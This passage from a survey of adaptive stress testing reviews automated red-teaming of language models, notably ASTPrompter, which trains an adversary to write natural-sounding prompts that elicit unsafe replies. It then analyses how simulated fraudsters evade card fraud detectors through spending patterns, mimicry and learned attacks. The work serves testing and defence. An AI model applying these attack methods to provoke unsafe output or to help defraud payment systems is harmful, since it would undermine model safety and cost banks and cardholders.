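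Preference training replaces tree search. At each turn, the adversary writes two alternatives, the defender replies to both, and the alternative with the higher reward is preferred. Each alternative then leads to a new turn, so three turns give 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pairs. The training algorithm, Identity Preference Optimization, aims to raise the probability of the preferred text relative to the other by a fixed amount, measured against the original model. This helps keep the adversary from drifting into gibberish. The updated adversary generates new pairs, so it learns from the defender's responses to its latest attempts.

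The main comparison used a version of Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, that had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The perplexities below are calculated from the reported average logarithms.

| Source of the prompts | Perplexity | Defender replies judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39 | 39.0% |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts known to elicit toxic text | 34 | 7.4% |
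| Untrained copy of the defender | 21 | 2.6% |
| AdvPrompter, an automated attack | 83 | 5.7% |
| Prompts written by people to provoke chatbots | 72 | 3.0% |

ASTPrompter's success rate is more than five times that of the best baseline, a fine-tuned model whose prompts were slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's. Hardy and colleagues summarise the results as a success rate 5.1 times higher with inputs 2.1 times more likely, but the two figures come from different comparisons. The factor of 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter and applies to each token.

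The success rates may also be biased. The adversary trained with the same classifier that scored the final test, so it may have learned to produce text that the classifier wrongly flags. All the results in the table come from a single training run.

Changing γ to give the likelihood term less weight made the attacks more successful and raised their perplexity. Yet within each method, including the baselines, low-perplexity prompts succeeded more often. The likelihood term matters because an adversary optimized only for success produces unusual prompts, even though predictable ones can work well.

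Hardy and colleagues argue that predictable prompts are more likely to arise in innocent use and harder to filter out. The evidence for the first claim is indirect, because perplexity measures how likely the defender is to write a prompt, not how likely its users are. The prompts written by people had more than three times the perplexity of the model's own text, but those people were trying to cause trouble, so the comparison does not show how ordinary users write. A record of real prompts would be better evidence.

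The attacks also worked on models the adversary had not trained against. An adversary based on Mistral 7B produced average unsafety scores between 0.66 and 0.76 with four defenders, and one based on TinyLlama scored between 0.06 and 0.07 with the same four. The scores depended almost entirely on the adversary. This makes the method a good source of unsafe conversations, but these tests provide little evidence about which defender is safer.

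Hardy and colleagues then used such conversations to retrain GPT-2, a 2019 model with no safety training, to prefer ordinary text to the adversary's. In two sets of attacks from the TinyLlama adversary, the average unsafety of GPT-2's replies fell from 0.082 to 0.046 and from 0.160 to 0.076. The scores for whole conversations fell much less, by 15% and 12%, because they include the adversary's text. The researchers did not train a new adversary against the retrained model, so other prompts might still cause it to fail.

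### Language models that drive

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, had language models make decisions for a vehicle on a simulated highway. Each model received a written description of the traffic and chose whether to change lanes, accelerate, decelerate or do nothing.

The search agent changes the model's prompt. It can remove information about position, speed, acceleration or lane, add sensor noise, shuffle the details, remove worked examples, or ask for cautious or aggressive driving. If at least one kind of sensor information must remain, these changes can be combined in 240 ways. The traffic stays frozen during a search, so each path is a series of edits to one prompt.

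The researchers sampled five decisions for each version of the prompt. They tried two measures of how much the decisions varied, assuming that variation indicates uncertainty. A third measure was the negative of the average driving reward, so it is high when the car crashes. At each step, the search agent's reward is the increase in the measure the tester has chosen. The sum of these increases depends only on the measure's final value, and likelihood does not affect it. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester could penalise the removal of sensors that seldom fail.

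The study compared a tree search over all the prompts with two searches that each covered about a quarter of them. With action diversity as the measure of variation, the full search found more than two different decisions in 45% of the prompts it tried, averaged across three small open models. The partial searches found them in 45% and 43%. Chakraborty and colleagues take this as a sign that a partial search is efficient. But a random quarter of the prompts should also give about 45%, so these figures do not show that the search was directed towards the problem cases.

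The differences between models are clearer. In the full search, the share was 60% for Llama 3.2 3B, 52% for Dolphin 3.0 8B and 24% for Qwen 3.0 8B.

The researchers also used the results to predict when a model would be uncertain in new traffic. On a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, the predictions scored between 45 and 88, depending on the model and the search. The researchers had difficulty finding prompts that reliably caused crashes in new situations. The searches covered only 20 traffic situations, which may be too few to generalise from. A developer could use the findings to choose or fine-tune a model, but the researchers did not test a fine-tuned one.

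### Later tests of models and agents

More recent tools for testing language models mostly search for failures without estimating how likely they are. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to generate questions with verified answers, favouring branches that have produced wrong answers and branches it has seldom tried. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests agents, which are language models with software that lets them carry out tasks such as editing code. It turns benchmark tasks into executable tests, which give a firmer definition of failure than a classifier's rating of a text. It checks that the tests work, then looks for the causes of failed runs.

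*ROBOGATE* (2026) searches for the boundary between settings where a learned robot controller succeeds and settings where it fails. The paper contrasts this with AST, which looks for sequences of events.

Language models add another difficulty because they often choose their words at random. An AST failure in a simulator with fixed seeds recurs when replayed, but a language model may fail once and then succeed on the same input. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk of mistaking luck for a pattern. The study compared three ways of running an agent on 80 tasks and used half the tasks to pick the best. The chosen method beat the standard one by 3.75 percentage points on those tasks but showed no advantage on the other 40, though a sample that small could have missed a real but modest advantage. A tester who reports the worst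 failure from a large search faces the same problem and would need to check whether the failure recurs in fresh runs.

### Sources of likelihood and evidence of repair

In their aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues used an encounter model built from radar records. The tests of learned systems have no comparable record of how often their disturbances occur.

| System under test | Likelihood measure | Where it comes from | Retrained and retested |
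|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | density of the extra force | assumed distribution | no |
| Taxiing aircraft | density of the largest pixel change | assumed bell curve | no |
| Lidar perception | density of the changes to the points | physical model of rain | no |
| Aircraft separation | none | – | no |
| Text generation | perplexity | the defender's own predictions | GPT-2, without a new search |
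| Driving by language model | none | – | no |

The rain model has the strongest connection to the physical world, though it doesn't include the probability of the rain itself. Perplexity reflects the large amount of real text the defender learned from, but it is still a proxy for what users will type. The bell curve for pixels is mainly a convenience. It scores small changes better than large ones, and the results don't justify interpreting it as anything more.

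A tester without data can at least state what the likelihood represents. Warner and colleagues did this for their commercial truck by using the largest sensor errors that a safety requirement would allow. The truck's planner was hard to test with random runs even though it follows hand-written rules. It had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, but the trained search agent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

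They also found a way to diagnose failures without access to the planner's code. They used a statistical technique to extract common patterns of sensor error from 300 of the agent's failures. The failures fell into three groups, and the largest contributions to the patterns came just before the collisions. Errors in the other vehicle's position along the road mattered more than errors in its sideways position. A tester could apply the same analysis to a neural network, since the analysis uses only the disturbances and the outcomes.

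## A credit card fraud detector under test

Most testers of learned systems had to invent a likelihood for their disturbances. For card payments, testers can estimate it from the millions of transactions that banks and payment companies have on record. A fraud detector is also easier to repair than a neural network, because people write part of it as explicit rules and can add another rule when a test reveals a gap.

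### How a card fraud detector works

In their 2017 article *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a five-layer detector modelled on the one their industrial partner routinely used.

1. The terminal checks the PIN, the number of attempts, the status of the card, the balance and the spending limit.
2. Blocking rules refuse requests that are clearly suspicious. They use only the details of the request, as in "if the payment is online and the website is unsecured, refuse it". A payment that passes these rules goes ahead.
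3. Scoring rules compare the payment with the card's history. For example, a rule might give a score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent.
4. A classifier, trained on past payments with known outcomes, estimates the probability that the payment is fraudulent.
5. Investigators call the cardholders about the most suspicious payments and block any card that a thief has used.

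The same payment can be ordinary for one customer and suspicious for another, so the scoring rules and the classifier use aggregated features. These summarise the card's recent use, such as the average amount spent per week, the number of payments that day and the location of the last purchase.

Investigators can check only a few payments a day, so most of the classifier's training data arrives late. The company waits some weeks for cardholders to dispute payments and then treats the undisputed ones as genuine. The company retrains the classifier, usually once a day, because nobody can edit it by hand. Investigators edit the rules by hand, adding some to counter new kinds of fraud and removing others that raise too many false alarms.

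Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) write in *SR-Fraud* that production fraud detectors typically combine a set of rules with a classifier built from many small decision trees. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *SAT-BO* that rules remain the main method at the company they worked with, because rules run quickly and people can understand them.

A fraud detector acts on a transaction when its score exceeds a threshold. The detector that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe only alerts an investigator, while other systems block the payment. In either case, lowering the threshold catches more fraud but inconveniences more honest customers.

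Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, derive a threshold from these costs for a system in use at Amazon, which either passes an order or sends it to an investigator. It should pass an order if the probability of fraud is below

1 − (v × d − c) / (v × (m + d) + f)

where v is the value of the order, m is the profit margin, d is the share of the value lost in a fraud, c is the cost of an investigation and f is the cost of annoying an honest customer.

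Suppose the margin is 10%, a fraud loses the other 90% of the order's price, an investigation costs $5 and annoying an honest customer costs $20. The shop should then pass a $100 order if the probability of fraud is below 29%, and a $500 order if it is below 14%. If annoying customers cost nothing, the limit for the $100 order would fall to 15%. The formula treats every honest order under investigation as a lost sale. If the shop kept the sale but still annoyed the customer, the limit for the $100 order would be about 23%.

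With any of these limits, the shop knowingly lets some fraud through. The developers of ACAS X similarly accepted some collision risk to reduce needless alerts.

### El-Awady's study

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Adversarial Learning in a Financial Environment* (El-Awady, 2021) applies AST to a simplified model of such a detector. The abstract describes the design and conclusions but gives no figures.

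The system under test combines business rules with a linear regression classifier based on historical payment data. The search agent acts as a fraudster, and the failure event is a successful fraud. El-Awady trained the agent by reinforcement learning, linked the most likely failure path to the classifier's limits, and discussed how more business rules could mitigate such failures.

A linear regression score is a weighted sum of the features of a payment:

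score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a feature, such as the amount, and each b is a weight the developer fits to past data. The developer turns the score into a classifier by choosing a threshold. The sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the score is not strictly a probability.

This form has two predictable weaknesses. A fraudster can always offset one suspicious feature by making another look more innocent, since only the sum counts. The score also can't reflect a combination, such as a large payment being suspicious only at night, unless the developer adds a feature for it. In particular, a classifier that scores payments one at a time can't take earlier payments into account unless some feature summarises the card's history.

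Tan and colleagues tested a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, as a fraud detector on production payment data. They gave it either a single payment or the payment with the customer's recent history. With the history, it blocked 5.1% of payments instead of 9.7%, yet the share of fraud it caught rose by 5.6 percentage points.

Business rules can catch some of the fraud a classifier misses. For example, a limit on the number of payments per day applies even if every payment has a low fraud score. The search agent has to find a series of payments that gets past both the classifier and the rules.

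*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) summarises El-Awady's problem differently, as maximising an attacker's revenue from a set of stolen cards. This differs from finding the most likely failure, because the most profitable series of payments may be an unlikely one.

### An example with three payments

The numbers in this illustrative example do not come from El-Awady's study. Payments come in three sizes, and the classifier adds 0.004 to the score for every dollar. The detector blocks any payment with a score of 0.5 or more.

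| Payment | Probability | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.6 | 0.2 | approve |
| $100 | 0.3 | 0.4 | approve |
| $150 | 0.1 | 0.6 | block |

A business rule allows at most three payments a day, including blocked ones. The failure event is $300 of approved payments in one day. For simplicity, everyone makes three payments a day, and each amount is independent of the others.

Three payments can form only 27 sequences, so a tester can check them all without a search algorithm. Exactly one sequence, three payments of $100, ends in failure. Its path likelihood is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. Replacing any of the payments with $50 leaves the total too low for a failure, and the detector would block a payment of $150.

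The path exposes a weakness in the detector: neither the classifier nor the business rule considers the day's total. The classifier scores each payment separately and approves all three, while the rule counts payments but doesn't add up their amounts.

A developer could add a rule that refuses any payment that would take the day's total above $250. This rule removes the only failure path, but it also refuses the third payment of every honest customer who makes three $100 payments in a day. If honest customers follow the same probabilities, that happens on 2.7% of their days.

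Other repairs would close the path too, at a much higher cost.

| Change to the detector | Most that anyone can spend in a day | Honest customers' days with a newly refused payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the daily total at $250 | $250 | 2.7% |
| Block scores of 0.4 or more | $150 | 65.7% |
| Score the day's running total, not each payment | $100 | 86.4% |
| Allow only two payments a day | $200 | 90.0% |

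For comparison, the original detector blocks at least one payment on 27.1% of days because of the $150 payments. The cap is the least disruptive repair because it affects only the failure path. This is a good argument for El-Awady's approach of adding business rules, since changing the threshold affects every payment of the same size.

### A longer horizon

The cap prevents failure only when the tester measures spending over a single day. If the tester instead defines failure as $300 approved over two days, someone can cause it by spending $150 each day, well below the daily limit.

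The most likely failure path is now six payments of $50, with a probability of 0.6⁶, or about 0.047. It is more likely than the original failure, even though it is twice as long, because two payments of $50 have a probability of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for one payment of $100.

The total probability of failure is far higher than the probability of this one path. About 88% of honest customers would have at least $300 approved over two days, so the test is counting ordinary spending as a failure. A two-day cap of $250 would rule out all of these paths, but it would also refuse at least one payment from each of those customers.

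A different amount gives yet another answer.

| Definition of failure | Daily cap | Most likely failure path | Its probability | Honest customers who reach the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 in one day | none | three payments of $100 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| $300 in one day | $250 | none | – | 0% |
| $300 in two days | $250 | six payments of $50 | 4.7% | 87.9% |
| $500 in two days | $250 | two payments of $100 and one of $50 each day, in any order | 0.29% for each order | 2.6% |
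| $600 in two days | $250 | none | – | 0% |

The last four rows describe the same detector under different definitions of failure. AST found a failure under two of the definitions and none under the other two, so a report that it found no failure means little without the horizon and the amount.

The example also shows the difference between likelihood and revenue. Over two days, a search agent that maximises revenue would take $500, the most that the cap allows. Each $500 path is only one-sixteenth as likely as the path of six $50 payments, which takes $300. The $500 paths are more useful to a bank that wants to limit its largest losses, while the $300 path is more useful for finding fraud that looks like normal spending.

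### The cost of a repair

A near mid-air collision is a bad outcome whoever causes it, but three payments of $100 are fraud only if a thief makes them. If the cardholder makes them, the detector should approve them. The same path can therefore be a failure or a success, depending on who makes the payments, which the detector can't observe directly.

If the disturbance model describes honest customers, the likelihood of a failure path is also the share of honest customers who behave exactly that way. A rule that blocks the path will block all of those customers too. Because AST ranks failures by likelihood, blocking the failures at the top of its list affects the most honest customers. Blocking an unusual failure path affects few of them, but AST ranks such paths low.

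Whether a repair is worth making also depends on how many thieves there are. Suppose a thief uses the card on one day in 1,000 in the example, and always makes three payments of $100. For every thief it stops, the cap refuses a payment from about 27 honest customers. It saves $100 per thief, so it loses money if each wrong refusal costs the bank more than about $3.70. If the thief learns of the cap and makes a third payment of $50 instead, the cap saves only $50 and the break-even cost halves.

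In a real detector, the developer can use the card's history to make the rule narrower. Three payments of $100 are normal for a customer who spends that much every day, but unusual for one who normally buys a $5 coffee. A cap that applies only when spending is far above the customer's average would affect fewer honest people, but a thief who has stolen a big spender's card could still avoid it.

Mastercard's *sharpening card fraud defenses in the age of risk* cites a Datos Insights study in which 69% of participants named high false-positive rates as a main concern of their executives. Only the loss of consumer trust ranked higher, at 76%.

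Payments that investigators wrongly refuse add to this cost. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, includes a policy that combines an automatic block on high scores with review by analysts. Over 20 simulated days, this policy refused an average of 404 legitimate transfers, 43 through the automatic rule and 361 through analysts. A tester who counts only automatic refusals could therefore badly underestimate the harm to honest customers. The simulator's estimate of the total financial harm, about 32,000 Brazilian reais, is less certain because it uses an assumed cost per refusal.

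### Checking a new rule before using it

A developer can estimate how often a rule will raise false alarms by running it on past payments. Some methods limit false alarms when choosing rules. *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one such method, RIFF, which extracts candidate rules from decision trees. RIFF repeatedly adds the rule that is most precise on the payments that earlier rules don't cover, as long as the share of honest payments that raise an alarm stays within a set limit.

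In Tan and colleagues' system, a language model gives every payment a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks payments at levels 4 and 5. Once a week, a second language model studies past mistakes and proposes rules that would move some payments across the boundary between levels 3 and 4. A conventional program then tests each rule separately on payments with known outcomes. If a rule would block more payments, the program calculates the share of fraud among the newly blocked ones. It accepts the rule only if a cautious estimate of that share is high enough compared with the detector's existing precision, which is the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent.

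When Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the decisions, these rules raised the share of fraud caught by 7.3 percentage points and precision by 5.4 points. The share of payments blocked rose only from 5.97% to 6.08%. In a comparison system, the language model kept notes on its past mistakes, and no program checked the notes. That system blocked 14.8% of payments with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 41.4% with GPT-5.4.

These results suggest that new rules need not be expensive if someone tests them first. But the exact percentages would differ in normal use, because the test data contained all the confirmed fraud from nine weeks and only a sample of the honest payments. About 5% of the test payments were fraudulent, probably a far higher share than among all payments.

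Past payments are less useful once a rule is in force. If the detector approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder will probably complain and alert the bank, but the bank may never find out that a blocked payment was honest. Tan and colleagues therefore estimate wrongful blocks from similar payments that the detector approved. A bank that adopted the $250 cap would have the same problem when it later decided whether to keep it.

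Luo and colleagues automate a process closer to El-Awady's, in which a program searches for a gap in the rules and uses it to create a new rule. Their example is a bank with three levels of customer, whose limits per transfer are $10,000, $5,000 and $1,000. The bank's experts forgot to write a rule for the third level, so a customer at that level could send $10,000.

The program looks for gaps by changing one detail of a real transaction, here the customer's level, and checking whether the altered transaction would get through. A constraint solver finds combinations of conditions that no existing rule catches. The program gives priority to gaps that affect a large share of past transactions. Like path likelihood in AST, this favours attacks that resemble real transactions. In the example, three of the four past transfers were for $10,000 or less, so the gap covers 75% of them.

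The program then reverses the attack to produce a new rule that third-level customers cannot make transfers of $10,000 or less. This closes the gap, but it also blocks every transfer those customers are entitled to make. A correct rule would limit them to $1,000. The mistake is easy to miss because the search measures how much of the past traffic an attack could imitate, not how many legitimate transfers the repair would block.

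### The reach of El-Awady's result

El-Awady's study is a demonstration on a simplified model, not a test of a deployed system. It supports the claim that a tester can express card fraud as an adaptive stress testing problem and use the resulting path to suggest new rules. It doesn't establish how often a real detector would fail or how much fraud the new rules would prevent.

This particular failure path may not apply to other classifiers. Production systems commonly use decision trees, which can represent combinations of features that a linear score misses. A path that exploits the linear form of the score might not work against decision trees, though they may have other weaknesses.

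It is also harder to say when a fraud has succeeded against a real detector. Lunghi and colleagues point out that investigators may review a payment after the detector has approved it and then block the card. Approval is therefore only a provisional success for the thief. A tester could define failure as money approved, as in the example, or as money the bank never recovers, and the two definitions could give different failure paths.

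The result also depends on which details of a payment the search agent may change. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much such choices matter on four financial datasets. With data on loan defaults, they first let an attack change records freely and then discarded the impossible ones, such as loans whose instalments did not match their terms, which left an average of 3.7 successful attacks. When they built the constraints into the attack and let it change only the details that a borrower controls, an average of 2,832.3 succeeded against the same model. With data on online payments, restricting the attack to details that a fraudster could control instead suppressed many attacks that had otherwise worked.

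Few researchers have tested card fraud detectors this way. In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) found only a handful of studies that apply adversarial techniques to credit card fraud.

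## Fraudsters who adapt to the detector

Lee et al. and Sitorus et al. both treat disturbances as random variables, which suits wind and sensor noise. Gusts do not depend on the autopilot's design, so a tester can estimate their probability from past weather and keep the estimate after changing the autopilot.

A fraudster chooses payments for gain, notices which ones the bank refuses, and tries something else. Adding a rule therefore changes which payments the fraudster is likely to make. This adaptation is the main conceptual objection to using AST on a fraud detector. The search agent in El-Awady's study plays a potential fraudster but looks for the most likely path to a successful fraud, so the tester has to decide whose behaviour "likely" refers to.

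### Three answers for the same detector

Much depends on that decision in the payment example. In the version with a $250 daily cap, a failure is $300 approved over two days. We assume that the simulation always runs for the full two days.

If the disturbance model describes honest customers, the most likely failure path is six payments of $50, as before.

Suppose the bank fits the model to thieves it caught before it introduced the cap. Those thieves attempted three payments a day, 80% of them for $100 and 10% each for $50 and $150. The most likely failure path is then six attempts to pay $100. The cap blocks the third attempt each day, so the thief takes $400.

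A thief who has learned about the cap would instead make two payments of $100 and one of $50 each day, taking $500 in total. The model of past thieves gives this path a very low probability because they had no reason to follow it before the cap existed.

| Whose behaviour | Failure path | Thief takes | Honest customers who do the same | Honest matches per thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | six payments of $50 | $300 | 4.7% | 47 |
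| Thieves caught before the cap | six attempts at $100 | $400 | 0.07% | 0.7 |
| A thief who knows the cap | two payments of $100 and one of $50 each day, in any order | $500 | 2.6% | 26 |

The last column assumes that thieves hold one card in 1,000 and all follow the path in that row.

### Likelihood as a measure of camouflage

That column also supports a good reply to the objection. Likelihood under honest behaviour does not have to predict what thieves will do. It can measure how hard an attack is to tell from normal use. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a card is in a thief's hands once the bank has seen a particular path:

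P(thief | path) = q × f / (q × f + (1 − q) × h)

Here q is the share of cards that thieves hold, f is how often thieves follow the path, and h is how often honest customers do. If q and f stay the same, a larger h makes the path weaker evidence of theft. In the example, about 58% of the cards with six attempts at $100 would be stolen, but only about 2% of those with six payments of $50. A better classifier could not improve on these figures from the amounts alone, because thieves and honest customers make identical payments.

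The reply justifies using honest customers as the reference population, but it changes what the result means. AST then finds the fraud that looks most like honest customers' behavior, which may not be the most harmful or most probable fraud.

A fraudster may want to look legitimate and still profit. *Market Manipulation* (Wang and Wellman, 2020) models this in financial markets. A simulated manipulator learns to make its orders resemble a normal trader's while still trying to manipulate the market, and a detector learns to tell the two apart.

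### A model of past fraudsters

Banks can estimate f, in addition to h, if they have enough records of fraud. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this with data from the payment company Ant International. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to find a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

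Their reward is a weighted sum of features of the next payment and the payments before it, such as whether someone switches cards after a refusal. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Compare real and simulated fraud. Raise the weights of features that are more common in the real fraud and lower the weights of those that are more common in the simulated fraud.
2. Train the simulated fraudster again with the new reward.

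The resulting policy gives probabilities for the next payment, given the earlier payments and the system's responses. A disturbance model in AST has the same form. However, this policy chooses from 64 candidate payments that the program redraws at each step, so a tester would also have to account for how likely each payment is to be among the candidates.

He and colleagues used the policy to generate extra training examples for detectors, not to search for failures. In a 30-day trial on live payments, the share of fraud that fell within the 2% of payments ranked riskiest rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one production detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for another. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses, or about $25 per payment.

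Tests on stored data were less consistent. On the company's main detector, the generated examples raised the same measure by 1.6 percentage points, but simply repeating real fraud examples raised it by 1.1 points. On another detector, TabFormer, the generated examples lowered it by 1.6 points.

The learned reward also helped pick out patterns for analysts. One of these, a series of rapid retries across several cards, appeared in 3.95% of fraudulent sequences and 0.25% of legitimate ones, making it about 16 times as common in fraud. But if only one sequence in 1,000 were fraudulent, about 98% of the sequences with this pattern would still be legitimate, by Bayes' rule.

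This approach captures how fraudsters reacted to refusals within a series of payments. It does not predict how they would change their plans in response to a new detector, because the simulated responses to payments stayed fixed throughout training.

### A fraudster who maximises gain

Another approach ignores likelihood and gives the search agent the fraudster's goal. In *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (2018), Mead, Lewris and colleagues at the University of Virginia trained a simulated thief to take as much money as possible. An earlier student project there used game theory to model the fraudster's best strategy and adapt the detector in advance.

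Mead and colleagues started with nearly 86 million card transactions from a large financial institution, of which about 0.1% were fraudulent. Their model of the thief is a small Markov decision process:

- The state is the number of small and large payments already made on the card.
- The action is to attempt another small or large payment.
- The reward is 5 for a successful small payment, 50 for a large one and 0 for a refusal, which ends the episode. The first payment also carries a charge of 50 for obtaining the card.

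The detector refuses any payment after the fifth. In the real data, 84% of the accounts with fraud had at most five fraudulent payments before detection. For the first five payments, a logistic regression classifier decides, using only the two counts and the size of the new payment. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fraudulent case above a random legitimate one, was 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

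The thief learned over 200 episodes, each with a new stolen card. It soon found the best policy against a fixed detector and kept it. The researchers then changed the classifier's threshold at random every 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1 episodes. They measured the share of the available gain that the thief captured at each threshold, counting a loss of $50 as zero. A thief who made $50 when $125 was possible would score (50 + 50) / (125 + 50), or 57%.

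The thief captured less as the detector changed more often, up to once every 16 cards. Changing it more often than that made little further difference. This suggests that a bank could hinder a learning fraudster without changing its detector after every theft.

The simulated thief, however, was poorly equipped to adapt to a changing detector. It valued each choice by a plain average over all earlier episodes, so results from an old threshold counted as much as recent ones. A thief that gave more weight to recent results might have recovered faster. The study also does not report how many honest payments the changing thresholds would block, which a bank would need to know before adopting the defence.

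### One payment with partly hidden features

The thief in the Virginia study always knows its state, because the classifier uses only the thief's own payments. Real detectors also use the cardholder's earlier payments and the history of the shop's terminal, which a thief seldom knows. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) built an attack for a thief with this limited knowledge.

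A payment has features the attacker controls, such as the amount, features the attacker knows but cannot change, and features the attacker does not know. The attacker may know the general design of the detector but not the weights of its classifier. A reinforcement learning agent sees the known features, chooses the controllable ones and receives a reward of 1 if the detector approves the payment or 0 if it does not. Each episode ends after one payment, and the next starts with new values for the features the agent cannot change.

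The baseline, mimicry, draws the controllable features from a statistical model of genuine payments. It had an advantage because it started with at least 1,000 real examples, while FRAUD-RLA started with none. Each detector combined a classifier with a rule that refused payments with extreme values. The classifier was either a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

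The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. "Simulated" data come from a generator of artificial card payments, and "real" data come from European cardholders in September 2013.

| Data and classifier | Features the attacker controls | FRAUD-RLA, first 300 attempts | FRAUD-RLA, first 4,000 attempts | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | all | 15% | 75% | 86% |
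| Simulated, random forest | payment details only | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | all | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, neural network | payment details only | 80% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, random forest | all | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Real, random forest | one quarter | 48% | 69% | 35% |
| Real, neural network | one quarter | 88% | 96% | 28% |

Mimicry did very well when the attacker controlled everything, which supports the idea that resemblance to honest behaviour measures how hard an attack is to detect. It did much worse when the attacker could not control the card and terminal histories, since a typical payment may not fit a particular card's history. A tester who uses honest behaviour as the disturbance model should therefore make the probabilities depend on that history, which AST allows.

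Lunghi and colleagues also cite evidence that most fraudsters do not seem to adjust their first payment on a stolen card to the cardholder's habits. A model of honest customers would then describe past fraudsters' behavior poorly, even if it is a good measure of camouflage.

FRAUD-RLA's results depend heavily on the classifier. When the agent controlled only the payment details, it beat the neural network almost every time but hardly improved against the random forest. The random forest did worse on the real data, but most features in that data had lost their meaning in an earlier transformation, and a real thief could not set them directly. The researchers also chose at random which features the attacker controlled.

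The number of attempts matters too. At a success rate of 28%, 4,000 attempts include 2,880 refusals, and the thief could lose a card with each one. In their 2023 review, Lunghi and colleagues had already asked how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat.

Treating each payment as a separate decision also leaves out failures that build up over several payments on one card, as in the payment example.

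### Both sides anticipate each other

All these simulated fraudsters respond to a detector, but a bank would like to anticipate their response when it chooses its detector. Game theory studies such choices. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other sees that move before responding.

A bank may not know how much a fraudster can observe. This matters less in the model of *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021), because the defender's strategy in either kind of equilibrium is min-max, which means that it minimizes the worst expected loss. This result assumes that the attacker gains what the defender loses, or a fraction of it.

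Standard game theory usually assumes common knowledge, in which each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, but banks and thieves do not share such information. Conventional risk analysis avoids this assumption but, as *Insider threat modeling* (2019) points out, cannot represent the strategic thinking of an intelligent opponent. Adversarial risk analysis attempts to model such an opponent without assuming common knowledge. The defender describes the attacker's decision problem, assigns probabilities to the unknown parts, and works out what the attacker would probably do.

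Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, use this method to build a classifier. They simulate many possible attackers with different aims, costs and beliefs, and find the best attack for each one. The share of simulated attackers who choose an attack is its estimated probability. The classifier then calculates how often fraud should produce an observed case x′:

p(x′ | fraud) = sum over x of p(x | fraud) × p(the attacker changes x into x′)

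Here x is what the attacker would have submitted without trying to deceive the classifier. The classifier compares the probability of an attacker producing x′ with that of an honest person producing it, and accounts for the cost of each kind of error.

The same procedure could supply a disturbance model for the payment example. If 700 of 1,000 simulated thieves did not know about the cap and 300 did, the forecast would be a 70% chance of repeated $100 payments and a 30% chance of the $500 plan. The bank would have to rerun the simulation after every change to its rules, because each change alters the thieves' best plans.

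The attacker's choice is hard to predict because it depends on beliefs about the defender, which may include beliefs about what the defender expects. Naveiro and colleagues stop this chain of beliefs at the level where the defender has no more information, and use a deliberately vague probability distribution there.

Fraud is their motivating example, but they tested the method on 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam. A spammer could add at most one word to a message. The new classifier was more than 90% accurate, better than a standard classifier that did not account for an attacker. These first tests favoured the new classifier because the spammer's aims and costs matched the averages the defender had assumed. When the spammer's beliefs differed from the assumed ones, accuracy stayed above 87%, and the method was more robust than a game-theoretic solution that treated those beliefs as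 known. When the assumptions were nearly right, allowing for too much uncertainty made the method perform worse.

Tests against undirected attackers can also make a defence look better than it is. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes software agents that defended a simulated computer network. They all scored significantly lower against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning than against attackers that chose each available route about equally often. The trained attacker may have preferred a route on which the defenders could observe fewer steps.

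### How the test rules change the result

Even when the attacker is seeking gain, how strong a detector appears depends on what the test allows the attacker to do. The loan-default results of Zeng and colleagues are one example, and their FraudBench benchmark contains others.

In the tests on online payments data, an unrestricted attack on a neural network produced no valid successes, because every altered record broke a rule, for example by giving a card a mixture of two types. Requiring the attack to keep the card type and similar categories valid raised the average to 93.7 valid successes. Also restricting it to details that a fraudster controls lowered the number to 4.3. With the loan data, adding this second restriction raised the number from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3.

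Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the features an attacker can change overlap with those the detector relies on. A bank can use this finding by giving more weight to information a fraudster can't alter. The exact counts are less useful, because the benchmark limits each change by its size in standardised units rather than by what it would cost a fraudster.

The choice of test can change which detector looks best. On the online payments, the neural network was the most robust of three models under an unrestricted attack, but a tree-based model came first when the researchers discarded invalid records afterwards. The neural network scored 0.432 after this filtering and 0.433 with no attack, so the filter had removed almost the whole effect of the attack, and the second ranking is weak evidence of robustness.

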